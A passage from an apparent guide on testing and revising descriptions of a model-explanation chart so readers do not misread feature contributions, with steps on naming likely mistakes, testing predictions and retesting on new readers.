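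**3. Stating the limits that matter and where to find the answer.** The research on learning mentioned earlier suggests that it helps to name the likely mistake as well as give the correct account. The developer could write, "A negative contribution compares this applicant with the average. It does not mean that a higher income would help. The curve below shows what would happen at other incomes." This is more useful than a general warning that explanations have limitations.

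**4. Testing readers' predictions on the questions marked "no".** The developer should choose applicants for whom the tempting assumption gives the wrong answer, such as someone whose score would fall if their income rose. Readers should predict what the model will do and say whether the description gave them the answer. Including some questions that the chart can answer would also show whether the warnings have made readers doubt everything.

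**5. Revising the description and testing it on new readers.** The first readers will have learned from the test, so their answers can't show whether the new version is clearer. Suppose 7 of 10 colleagues wrongly say the original chart shows the score would rise, and 2 of 10 others make the same mistake with the new version. That is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the developer should test more people if much depends on the result.

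If readers still make the same mistake, stating the conclusion directly or showing an example in which their assumption fails may help more than a longer warning. The hotel-review workers had accurate warnings beside the ten reviews where the AI was least reliable, but seem not to have known what to do with them. The capture-the-flag participants had complete rules but often could not work out what followed from them.
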